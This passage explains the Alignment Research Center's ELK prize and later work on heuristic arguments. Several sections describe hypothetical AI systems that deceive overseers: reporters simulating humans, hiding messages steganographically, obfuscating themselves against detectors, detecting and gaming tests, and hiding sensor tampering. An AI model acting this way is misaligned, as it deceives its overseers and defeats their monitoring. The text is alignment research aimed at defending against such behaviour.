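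Christiano didn't want theory to replace experiments. He expected that even a very good algorithm on paper would need far more applied work than theoretical work, and that experiments might turn up facts that make alignment easier. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered.

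## The ELK prize and the counterexamples to its proposals

In January 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder's side of the game and offered prizes for good strategies. To win, an entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. It didn't have to solve ELK. ARC promised $5,000 for any entry that did this, and $50,000 for one that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also hoped the contest would help people understand the problem well enough to start working on it.

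The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 distinct proposals before 14 January, and that eight of the proposals won prizes totaling $70,000. The list of winners has only seven names, with Jacob Hilton's appearing twice. Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

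ARC received 197 proposals before the contest closed in February. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000. ARC warned that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls, and that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

### More sensors and more experiments

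Entries had to survive counterexamples, including some that ARC had published after its 2021 report. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to suggestions from several readers, mostly about using better evidence to catch tampering.

One suggestion was to install extra cameras or microphones that the predictor never has to forecast, and to show their readings to the people who label the data. But a human simulator can forecast those readings too, and then output what a person would conclude from all the readings together. It may be able to infer which sensors exist with little computation, perhaps from the owner's past habits. If it is unclear whether a sensor exists, the simulator can include predicted readings for it anyway.

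Another proposal was to train a model on descriptions of many real sensors and their readings, then ask what a sensor that nobody installed would have shown. Because every sensor described in training existed, a model given a description of one that doesn't may infer that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict accordingly. A commenter replied that this failure would at least be obvious, since the owner might see static, whereas a human simulator's errors look like good news. ARC also worried that no sensor would help with some kinds of tampering. For example, tiny machines might replace everything in the room with copies and, if someone broke an egg, produce the sound and the yolk.

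The owner could also look for evidence afterwards, by asking another AI to design an experiment that would expose a theft. The tampering may already have reached the instruments, though, or the experiment might itself tamper with something and so "reveal" a problem in a room where nothing was wrong. A possible fix is to trust only short experiments, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new tampering. ARC supposes that $10N + 100$ steps of tampering take $N$ steps to undo. A 200-step job then takes only 10 steps to expose, but a 3,100-step job takes 300, which is longer than a fresh 200-step job. By this test the most thoroughly corrupted room would look cleaner than an untouched one. (ARC's own example stops at 1,100 steps, which by its formula isn't quite enough.)

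The last idea was that hidden tampering might resemble visible tampering. An AI that hacks a camera has to specify what the camera will show, and a slightly different specification would make it show something absurd. ARC's counterexample is an AI that begins by installing a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a particular hash, a short code that changes if any action changes. Any variation on its plan then does nothing, so a person never sees a botched version. ARC claimed only that such failures are possible and didn't try to estimate how likely they are.

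### Random answers and scrambled simulators

Two kinds of entry earned honorable mentions but no prizes. The first kind rewards reporters for being sensitive to changes that the footage doesn't show. If the diamond disappears but the footage stays the same, only the direct translator's answers change. ARC received several proposals to reward this sensitivity, for instance by favouring reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state or are hard to predict.

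A reporter can earn that reward by answering at random. Suppose a person watching the footage would think there was a 95% chance the diamond was safe. The reporter can treat some arbitrary part of the predictor's state as a random seed and answer "yes" 95% of the time. More generally, it can use the seed to pick one complete world from those the person would consider possible, and describe that world. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but have nothing to do with the theft. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, so does simulating a person and picking at random. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best of these proposals honorable mentions.

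Other entrants tried to recognise the simulator by looking for something like a model of human reasoning, which it has to include. Calvin McCarter's entry, which aimed for "mind-blindness", trains a detector to predict the activations of a purpose-built human simulator from the reporter's activations. It also trains the reporter to make the detector fail. Related proposals measure how much one would have to change the reporter for it to predict human behaviour well.

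The counterexample is an obfuscated simulator. Many cryptographers think it plausible that a program can be rewritten so that nobody can do anything with it except run it, a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. A reporter obfuscated this way would still answer questions as a person would, but examining its internals would not help a detector. The same counterexample defeats two entries that extended ARC's penalty on reporters that fit many predictors to also cover reporters that someone could easily convert into that kind.

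One participant objected that obfuscation takes enormous computing resources. A 2017 attempt to obfuscate a function that checks whether 32 bits are all ones took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. ARC answered that the overhead is a constant factor for a given level of security, so it stops mattering once translation takes enough computation. The participant accepted this as a counterexample but still expected the detector to work in practice, because the rest of the network has to be able to read a network's activations. That seems a good reason to try the method on real models, but under ARC's rules a scrambled simulator only has to be possible to count as a counterexample.

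### Making the reporter useful to a second AI

Random answers are varied but not very useful, so the most popular prize-winning idea was to give the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter if the answers helped that AI with some task. ARC credits 16 winning entries to this family, more than to all the others together. In most of them, the second AI guessed the predictor's activations. In others, it forecast future observations, or tried to tamper with or defend the sensors. An honest answer such as "the thief has the diamond" provides a lot of easily usable information about the predictor's state. A random answer may contain as much information in principle, but a second AI with limited computing power might be unable to extract it.

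The weakness is steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. A reporter can phrase "yes" in two ways and use the choice to send one bit. Ten such choices can encode any of 1,024 messages, and a person who reads only for meaning would notice none of them. When people don't know the answer to a question, the reporter can also use its answer as a signal. ARC thought that such channels are essentially always available, so it gave proposals with this weakness only an honorable mention.

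The winning proposals required the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another, and either restricted it to a few standard answers or removed variations in wording. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that describes a consistent but false world and encodes its message in its choice of world. For example, it might use claims about events on the far side of the moon, which don't affect any other answer. The owner can avoid asking about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many details of the room undetermined. One of these is whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter may encode its message in the answer that matters most to the owner. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always do this efficiently. The proposals won prizes because the counterexample relied on the further pessimistic assumption that it could.

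In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022) describe a winning design in which the predictor can make its forecast only by questioning the reporter. If some training situations require more than human understanding, a human simulator leaves out information the predictor needs, and the forecast gets worse. They concede that the reporter could hide information in its answers, or that the predictor could ask what the input was and do its own thinking. They propose penalties for long, high-entropy or unnatural answers, but agree that these don't deal with ARC's harder kind of steganography. Passing all the information through human language could also make the forecasts worse. They hope a high-level summary will be enough to predict well, which may be true of a diamond on a pedestal but is much less clear for the cases that led ARC to require competitive performance.

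A related proposal lets the predictor describe its state in human terms to an assistant that reasons as people do but perhaps better. A simulator would make the assistant useless, because the predictor would already have done all the assistant's reasoning to simulate it. But the predictor could still get useful work from the assistant dishonestly, by describing a fictional room where a computer in the corner runs whatever calculation the predictor needs and making the computer's output crucial to what happens next.

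The anonymous winner "P" had a version that ARC never clearly broke. P's model learns how probable the predictor's state $z$ is, given a question $Q$ and an answer $A$, and then finds the answer by Bayes' rule:

$$P(A \mid Q, z) \propto P(A \mid Q)\, P(z \mid Q, A).$$

The model's objective is to match the true distribution of $z$, so it gains nothing by hiding messages. P also argued that an honest model could go straight from "diamond" to a representation of a diamond, while a dishonest one would first have to work out every situation in which a person would say "diamond". ARC at first misread the proposal, then agreed that this version was more promising. It suspected that something like its counterexample to penalising late information would apply, but had only an informal sketch.

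### What happened when people built something similar

After winning a prize, Cunningham (2022) took up the steganography problem in *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*. The plan uses two networks that write notes about their internal states. Both have learned ordinary language from people, so they should use words in the same way, but there is no reason for them to develop the same secret code. The developers regularly save a copy of each network, then train each network to write only what both saved copies would be likely to write. This should remove the codes and keep the ordinary meanings. Cunningham warned that the codes might quickly return once training went back to rewarding informative notes.

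In 2023 Cunningham tested the central assumption on image classifiers that identify 200 species of bird by first scoring 109 visible features, such as wing pattern. When both stages trained together, the classifier got about 70% of species right, against 40% when the feature stage trained first and by itself. But when Cunningham replaced the scores with the true features, the jointly trained classifier got 15% right and the other got 30%. The jointly trained classifier had evidently been using its feature scores to carry other information. Separately trained classifiers encoded this information in very similar ways, so that one could use another's scores, though classifiers that didn't start from the same pre-trained network shared much less. These were numerical scores and not sentences, but the result counts against the plan, because developers would normally start both note-takers from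 the same pre-trained model. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) criticize classifiers of this type more broadly, on the grounds that a component that predicts a concept may contain information about other things too.

In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a much larger system with a similar structure. One copy of a language model is trained to describe an activation (the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer), and another copy is trained to rebuild the activation from the description. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the description, training reduces the average of $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$, where $R$ is the second copy. The rebuilt activations capture 60–80% of the variation in the originals. This objective doesn't require the descriptions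 to be readable or meaningful, so the developers keep them readable by first training the system on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then penalising it for drifting from that starting point.

The descriptions have some connection with what the model is doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit" and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse". They then used the difference between the two rebuilt activations to change the rhyme, which worked about half the time. However, the descriptions include invented details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, one might name a king the passage never mentions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation, and that a false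 sentence can do this as well as a true one. This is close to ARC's objection to the 2022 proposals. So far the descriptions seem to be right about themes more often than about particulars. That is useful to an investigator, but an owner who asks about one diamond needs the particulars.

### Requiring smooth answers

Sam Marks proposed a penalty on sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In one example, a thief repeatedly raises a screen with a false picture of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each attempt after that. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator reports nine thefts and then, after a tiny change in the thief's speed, a safe diamond.

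To use this, the developers have to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states. ARC answered that the predictor may store its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can make it describe a very different world, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change sharply. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't clearly help, because the world isn't always smooth. A slightly faster ball may end up somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found a definition of smoothness by which the translator was always smoother than the simulator.

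### Limiting what the reporter can read

Six winning entries, like ARC's penalty on late information, tried to exploit the fact that the two reporters need different parts of the predictor's state. Some would penalise the reporter for each activation it reads. Others would train another model to recover the footage from the activations the reporter reads, and penalise the reporter if that model succeeded.

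If the reporter can choose its activations case by case, ARC's counterexample has the same structure as the one for late information. Establishing what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than establishing what is true, and the penalty then favours the dishonest answer. Forcing the reporter to use a fixed set of activations for each question avoids this, but a predictor that keeps a running list of facts may have no fixed place for storing the diamond's location. The place could depend on which other facts it recorded first.

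The developers could instead train many reporters, each on a random selection of activations, and hope that some selections allow translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 and simulation needs five. A random selection has to keep about 99.5% of the predictor's activations to have even a 1% chance of including all 1,000, and it will then include the simulator's five about 98% of the time.

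Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, as well as P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version $Z$ must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions $S$ but not enough to reconstruct the footage. They hoped that a reporter unable to tell what people will see would also be unable to tell what they will believe. ARC replied that the compressor itself could simulate a person, find the probabilities that this person would give to the possible answers to $S$, and store the result in the shortest possible code. This would compress better than any honest method because it discards everything that means nothing to people. It would also preserve their mistakes.

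The obvious way to compute such a code is to go through every possible world, which is infeasible. ARC knew of shortcuts in some settings but didn't know whether they exist in general. ARC expected the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and imitate people in others. This is one of the less convincing counterexamples, and the proposal seems to put a dishonest reporter at a disadvantage.

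### Changing the predictor's mind

Abram Demski's entry tests whether the reporter's answers have the right causes and effects. A person picks a hypothetical, such as "What if the thief had taken the diamond?" The developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that this happened. They then rerun the rest of the predictor's computation, ask the reporter other questions, and have people judge whether the new answers make sense together. A translator reads the predictor's representation of the theft itself, so changing that representation should also change whatever the theft would cause. A simulator instead reads the forecast footage at the end of the computation, where a change has no further effects.

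ARC thought the surgery might work if each answer depended on a few known variables, but that isn't the case for a predictor that keeps a running list of facts. A reporter for such a predictor can learn to detect the test. It checks one part of the predictor's state and simulates a person as long as that part looks normal. If the part looks altered, the reporter treats the change as a coded hypothetical and simulates a person who assumes the hypothetical is true. Altering this one part is then the smallest change that produces the required answer, so the procedure selects it, and the answers that follow all seem reasonable. The training rewards this behaviour, even though it sounds contrived.

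### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed starting with a predictor simple enough that honesty is the easiest way to answer questions. Developers then train a series of slightly stronger predictors $M_1, \dots, M_N$ with reporters $R_1, \dots, R_N$, and penalise only the complexity of the change from $R_k$ to $R_{k+1}$. Switching from translation to simulation always incurs some penalty, because the new reporter has to acquire a model of people. If each predictor is close enough to the one before, updating the translator should incur a smaller penalty. ARC compares this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest, since dishonesty would take a bigger update.

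The difficulty arises when a predictor starts representing the world in a new way. In ARC's Game of Life example, a predictor could at first use only cells, then start averaging in a forecast based on gliders (patterns that move across the grid), with a weight of perhaps 1%. Its output would hardly change, but an honest reporter would suddenly need a complete second translator for the glider-based part, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The reporter could then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

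A predictor that uses both methods might have its own way to convert gliders into cells, which the reporter could use. ARC replied that the predictor may perform better if it uses the same capacity to improve the new method. This is a further assumption about which kind of improvement helps more, and researchers could test it on real models as they grow.

### Entries that came back to known problems

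Many entrants tried to extrapolate from better and better human judgment. Let $H(n)$ be the $n$th overseer in a series that eventually reaches the truth. A reporter trained on the first $N$ overseers might generalise to the limit, but it might equally stop at some later $H(M)$ that still misses some tampering. Labelling each answer with its $n$ prevents the reporter from using one overseer for everything. The reporter may then learn how the developers produced the data, and behave badly when asked about an $n$ that the developers could never have used.

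Training in simulated worlds would supply true labels for everything, but ARC doubted that anyone could build enough realistic simulations, and a simulation learned from data would have its own ELK problem. Hiding random parts of the input makes it harder for the human simulator to predict what a person would say, but it can still give its best guess. Proposals that reward answers for being useful to a human rather than to a second AI can favour the human simulator. Its answers describe a world that works as the human expects, so a person who relies on them will predict the footage well.

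Some entrants wanted to train many reporters and keep those that agree, which helps only if some of them are honest. If training tends to produce human simulators, the reporters that agree will tend to be human simulators too. Others returned to the idea of giving the human labellers AI assistance, but ARC's human simulator already models people with as much of that help as the budget allows.

### What ARC and the entrants learned

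ARC found that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Several still contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. The convergence suggests that the 2021 report had covered the natural ideas fairly well, although every entrant had read that report and was trying to get past the same counterexamples. In the discussion that followed, ARC's researchers said that in about nine months of work they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found a core obstruction. One of them put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at about a third.

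Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education, spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He didn't think his proposals were real progress on alignment, but felt that he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, another entrant described losing a lot of time on ideas that led nowhere, but also coming away with a grasp of the basics of modern machine learning. A pseudonymous entrant who won nothing received a few short comments and then no reply to a follow-up, and couldn't tell whether their analysis was wrong or just too confused to be worth answering.

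David Dalrymple, who had won a retroactive prize for an earlier idea, gave part of the credit to a comment by Scott Viteri. He estimated that he would have been half as likely to have the idea without it, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. He based this share on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first and half the value if it comes second, for an average of a quarter.

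The pseudonymous entrant had also complained that the contest never made clear what one could assume about the AI's architecture. A commenter on the results extended this into an objection to ARC's method, arguing that training data never fully determine a model's behaviour, so the rest must depend on the model's structure, which a strategy that has to work for every possible model can't rely on. ARC didn't expect to relax that requirement until it found a fundamental reason why the original problem was impossible. The contest gives the objection some support, since the smoothness penalty and the fixed sets of activations both failed against a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences, and nobody had shown that real predictors do this.

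## Heuristic arguments as a formal notion of explanation

ARC designed each penalty to recognise an honest reporter by a side effect of honesty, such as a short program or quick answers, but each time it could describe a predictor for which honesty didn't have that side effect. After the contest, ARC largely stopped looking for such penalties. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives that ARC no longer pursues.

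ARC turned instead to the reasons behind a model's output. The SmartVault's predictor normally forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a plan involves tampering with the camera, the predictor may forecast the same picture because of the tampering. An owner who could tell that the picture had an unusual cause could reject the plan without trusting a reporter. This requires a definition of what it means for an output to have a cause or reason. A program must be able to apply the definition, because ARC doesn't assume that people will understand the models. ARC had no such definition in 2021.

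Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked for a formal notion of explanation in mathematics, where people often have good reasons to believe things that nobody can prove. They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It proceeds step by step, like a proof, but ends in a best estimate that can be revised. The paper poses the problem of formalizing such arguments but doesn't solve it.

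### Counting twin primes

Heuristic arguments depend on one default rule. If you have probabilities for two events $A$ and $B$ but know nothing about how they are related, you estimate the probability that both happen as $P(A)P(B)$. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$, the default is $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of it.

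Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes $(x, x+2)$ such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$. If we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, both happen with probability $1/(\ln N)^2$, so there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. For $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, that is $1{,}000{,}000/190.9$, or about 5,240.

But the two events are related. The numbers $x$ and $x+2$ are both odd or both even, so the chance that neither is divisible by 2 is 1/2, where independence would give 1/4. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it, because $x$ and $x+2$ are never both multiples of 3. The chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, where independence would give 4/9, so we multiply by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. The product of all these factors is about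 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 6,920.

The true count is 8,169. The remaining gap has little to do with independence. It arises because $1/\ln N$ is the density of primes near $N$, and primes are more common among smaller numbers. If we use the right density at every point, the estimate becomes

$$1.32 \int_2^N \frac{dt}{(\ln t)^2} \approx 8{,}250.$$

| Estimate for $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ | Pairs | Error |
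| --- | --- | --- |
| $N/(\ln N)^2$ | 5,240 | −36% |
| The same, times 1.32 | 6,920 | −15% |
| The integral without the factor 1.32 | 6,250 | −24% |
| The integral with the factor 1.32 | 8,250 | +1% |

The same reasoning fails completely for consecutive numbers. It again predicts about 5,240 pairs of primes $(x, x+1)$ below a million, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

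Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. They expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 but wouldn't be too surprised to find none or several (there are four). The second is that someone may notice a connection that changes the whole calculation. The estimated probabilities don't include this second kind, so even a probability of 1 can turn out to be wrong.

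A proof is much harder because it has to rule out every such connection. In September 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 had set a record by proving that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart (*张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼*, 2026). The twin prime conjecture needs a gap of 2, though the heuristic argument for it takes only a few lines.

Most revisions are smaller than the one for consecutive numbers. For Fermat's equation $a^4 + b^4 = c^4$, the first heuristic estimate gives a 2.8% chance that there is any solution in positive whole numbers. Checking the case $a = 6$ by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution can be scaled to give others, so we only need to count solutions without a common factor, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 2.2%.

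For cubes, the heuristic predicts that a solution almost surely exists, but none exists. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution arises in this way from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a peculiarity of the equation. They point to $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$, for which a similar heuristic predicts infinitely many but sparse solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

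The three also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because nobody has a formal standard that would stop people from finding convincing arguments for false conclusions.

### A program that weighs arguments

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}$ takes a quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, and always returns a number, even if the set is empty. It takes a set because no single heuristic argument settles a question. Alice may have a reason to think $X$ is large and Bob a reason to think it is small, and the estimate should reflect both. To get the probability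 of a statement, we let $X$ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator with six properties. In the formulas, "$\dots$" stands for any set of arguments, the same on both sides.

- The estimate of a constant is that constant: $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(c, \dots) = c$.
- Estimates are linear: $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(aX + bY, \dots) = a\,\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \dots) + b\,\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \dots)$.
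- The estimator respects proofs. For any proof that $X \ge 0$ there is a matching argument $\pi_*$ such that $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_*, \dots) \ge 0$, whatever the other arguments are.
- An irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(XY, \dots) = \widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \dots)\,\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y, \dots)$.

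The list isn't fully formal, since it relies on words like "irrelevant" and "reason", but it still rules out some natural candidates. Consider an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds it has. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are complicated quantities, and all anyone can prove is that each equals 0 or 1. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These four quantities add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2, so the estimator isn't linear. A sensible estimate would be 1/4 for each.

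In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also didn't think having all six would guarantee sensible estimates.

### Valid arguments that make an estimate worse

We would also like a seventh property, that a valid argument never moves the estimate further from the truth, but Christiano and colleagues don't expect any estimator to have it. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ and we have no idea which, so we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the estimate to 1. If $B = C = -1$, the sum is $-1$, and the correct proof has increased our error from 1 to 2.

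An estimator might still avoid errors that it could have predicted. In ordinary probability theory, the law of iterated expectations states that your current estimate equals the average of the estimates you might have after learning something new. In the example, learning the value of $A$ will move the estimate to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and these average to 0. ARC looked for a counterpart in a 2024 paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, and presents it as one possible coherence property to help in the search for a formal definition. The paper also gives a semi-formal account of how explanations could be used to estimate rare behaviour and distinguish between mechanisms.

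Averages of this kind assume that nobody chose the argument in order to mislead. Take the infinite sum

$$X = \sum_{x=1}^{\infty} \frac{f(x)}{x^s}, \qquad \tfrac12 < s < 1,$$

where each $f(x)$ is $+1$ or $-1$ without any pattern. The sum is almost surely finite, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone who points out only positive terms can push the estimate as high as they like, and someone else can then push it as low as they like.

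A debate between the two doesn't help. Suppose a third of the values $f(x)$ are 2 and the rest are $-1$. The values average zero, but the debater who wants a high estimate can name a 2 on every turn, while the opponent can only name a $-1$. The estimate then grows without limit, although the true sum is finite. Even a proof that $X$ lies between two bounds isn't enough, because for some bounded quantities the estimate can swing between the bounds forever.

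All of these quantities are contrived, and Christiano and colleagues hope that estimates of more ordinary ones stabilize quickly. Their test for a good estimator depends on this, because the estimator must accept a formal version of the twin prime argument and then keep roughly the same estimate whatever misleading arguments anyone adds. They concede that if cherry-picking could distort estimates of arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question. The Alignment Research Center still counts cherry-picking among its open subproblems.

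### Cumulant propagation

The best concrete estimator in the 2022 paper estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which applies a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications to its inputs. Each input $z_i$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The crudest method estimates the mean at every step and treats all quantities as independent. For the circuit $(z_1 + z_2)(1 + z_2)$, the means of the two factors are 0 and 1, so the method gives 0. The true mean is 1, because both factors contain $z_2$. We can fix this by tracking covariances too, since $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$ and the covariance here is 1.

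Products of three or more quantities can also depend on interactions that don't appear in any pair. Cumulants measure these. The first cumulant $\kappa(X)$ is the mean and the second, $\kappa(X, Y)$, is the covariance. The third is what remains of the average of a three-way product after subtracting everything that means and covariances account for. This works out to

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big],$$

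where $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$ are the three means. If one of the variables is independent of the others, this is zero. The presumption of independence can therefore take a more general form, in which we assume that a cumulant is zero until someone gives us a reason to calculate it.

Cumulant propagation goes through the circuit in order and computes the cumulants of each new quantity from those of earlier ones. For a sum, they simply add up. For a product, the rule for the covariance with some other quantity $Z$ is

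$$\kappa(XY, Z) = \kappa(X, Y, Z) + \kappa(X)\,\kappa(Y, Z) + \kappa(Y)\,\kappa(X, Z),$$

and there are similar rules for higher cumulants. A large circuit has far too many cumulants to compute them all. An argument, in this system, is a list of the ones worth tracking, and the algorithm sets all the others to zero. To combine several arguments, it merges their lists.

Christiano and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants gave better estimates in practice, though they don't report the experiments. They consider the method inadequate all the same, because it doesn't respect proofs. It can produce a negative estimate for the average of a square. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and the argument tells us to track $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) = 0.9$ but not $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. Then

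$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\big] = 6 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = -1.2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z),$$

and setting the unknown covariance to zero gives $-1.2$.

The algorithm could replace every negative result with 0, but this would discard the information behind the estimate, and a simple version would no longer be linear. A better guess for the missing covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which makes the answer $0.42$. Repairs like this take only some extra computation for covariances, but Christiano and colleagues knew of none for higher cumulants that avoided an exponential slowdown. The method later proved useful for wide random neural networks, the subject of *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

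### From estimates to explanations

The definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't require it to explain anything. A program that averages a circuit's output over a thousand random inputs meets this definition and is often accurate. But it would return much the same number for an obfuscated version of the circuit that computes the same function, and its answer doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. Replacing the random inputs with a fixed list of random-looking ones doesn't change this.

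Christiano and colleagues describe sampling as inductive and the reasoning they want as deductive. Suppose we are estimating a sum with $2^{256}$ terms, and a thousand randomly chosen terms all equal 7. By induction, the other terms are probably 7 as well. Deductively, we have learned only about those thousand terms, and to learn about the others we have to examine how the sum is defined. Christiano and colleagues couldn't state this distinction formally, which is a serious gap because the application to ELK needs a deductive estimator.

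A deductive argument can also be a poor explanation. Imagine a circuit with 20 inputs that always outputs 1. We can prove this by trying all $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations of inputs, but the output at each step is 1 for no apparent reason, so the proof is as mysterious as the fact. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the quality of an argument $\pi$ as an explanation of a fact $\varphi$ is something like

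$$\log \widetilde{\mathbb{P}}(\varphi, \pi) - |\pi|,$$

where $\widetilde{\mathbb{P}}(\varphi, \pi)$ is the estimated probability of the fact given the argument, and $|\pi|$ is the argument's length. Suppose we use logarithms to base 2 and would otherwise treat each output as a coin toss. With no argument at all, the score is $-1{,}048{,}576$. The exhaustive proof makes the fact certain, so the first term becomes 0, but a million steps of at least one bit each leave the score no better than before. A 500-bit proof that used the structure of the circuit would score $-500$.

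ARC's researchers thought length was too crude a measure of how surprising an argument is. ARC's 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* developed the idea into surprise accounting, a way to measure the quality of an explanation. An algorithm would need such a measure to search for good explanations. ARC calls surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details.

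Formal proof, the obvious alternative, would give certainty, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that we have any reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small neural networks. Heuristic arguments don't give certainty, but a program can check them, as it can proofs, without any person understanding them.

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks usually want explanations that people can understand, and they test these explanations by experiment. Redwood Research, another alignment organisation, introduced one such test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. A researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of a network carry which information. The test then replaces each part's activity with its activity on other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right, and measures how much the network's performance drops. A small drop counts in favour of the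 hypothesis.

In ARC's terms, causal scrubbing is inductive because it depends on running the network on samples, and it reveals little about behaviour too rare to appear in those samples. It also doesn't penalise a hypothesis for being long. The hypothesis that every detail of the network matters passes perfectly because it allows no replacements, though surprise accounting would score it very poorly. But people can already run causal scrubbing on real networks, while surprise accounting still lacks a precise definition.

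### Does everything surprising have an explanation?

ARC's approach works only if good explanations exist. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, and ARC wants to explain this difference in terms of the network's structure. Some of the difference may have no explanation, or none short enough to be useful.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle, which says that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would assume there was a reason. In a real example from 1853, Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took decades to explain this. There are heuristic reasons to expect primes and their powers, taken together, to be evenly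 split between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must lean towards 3.

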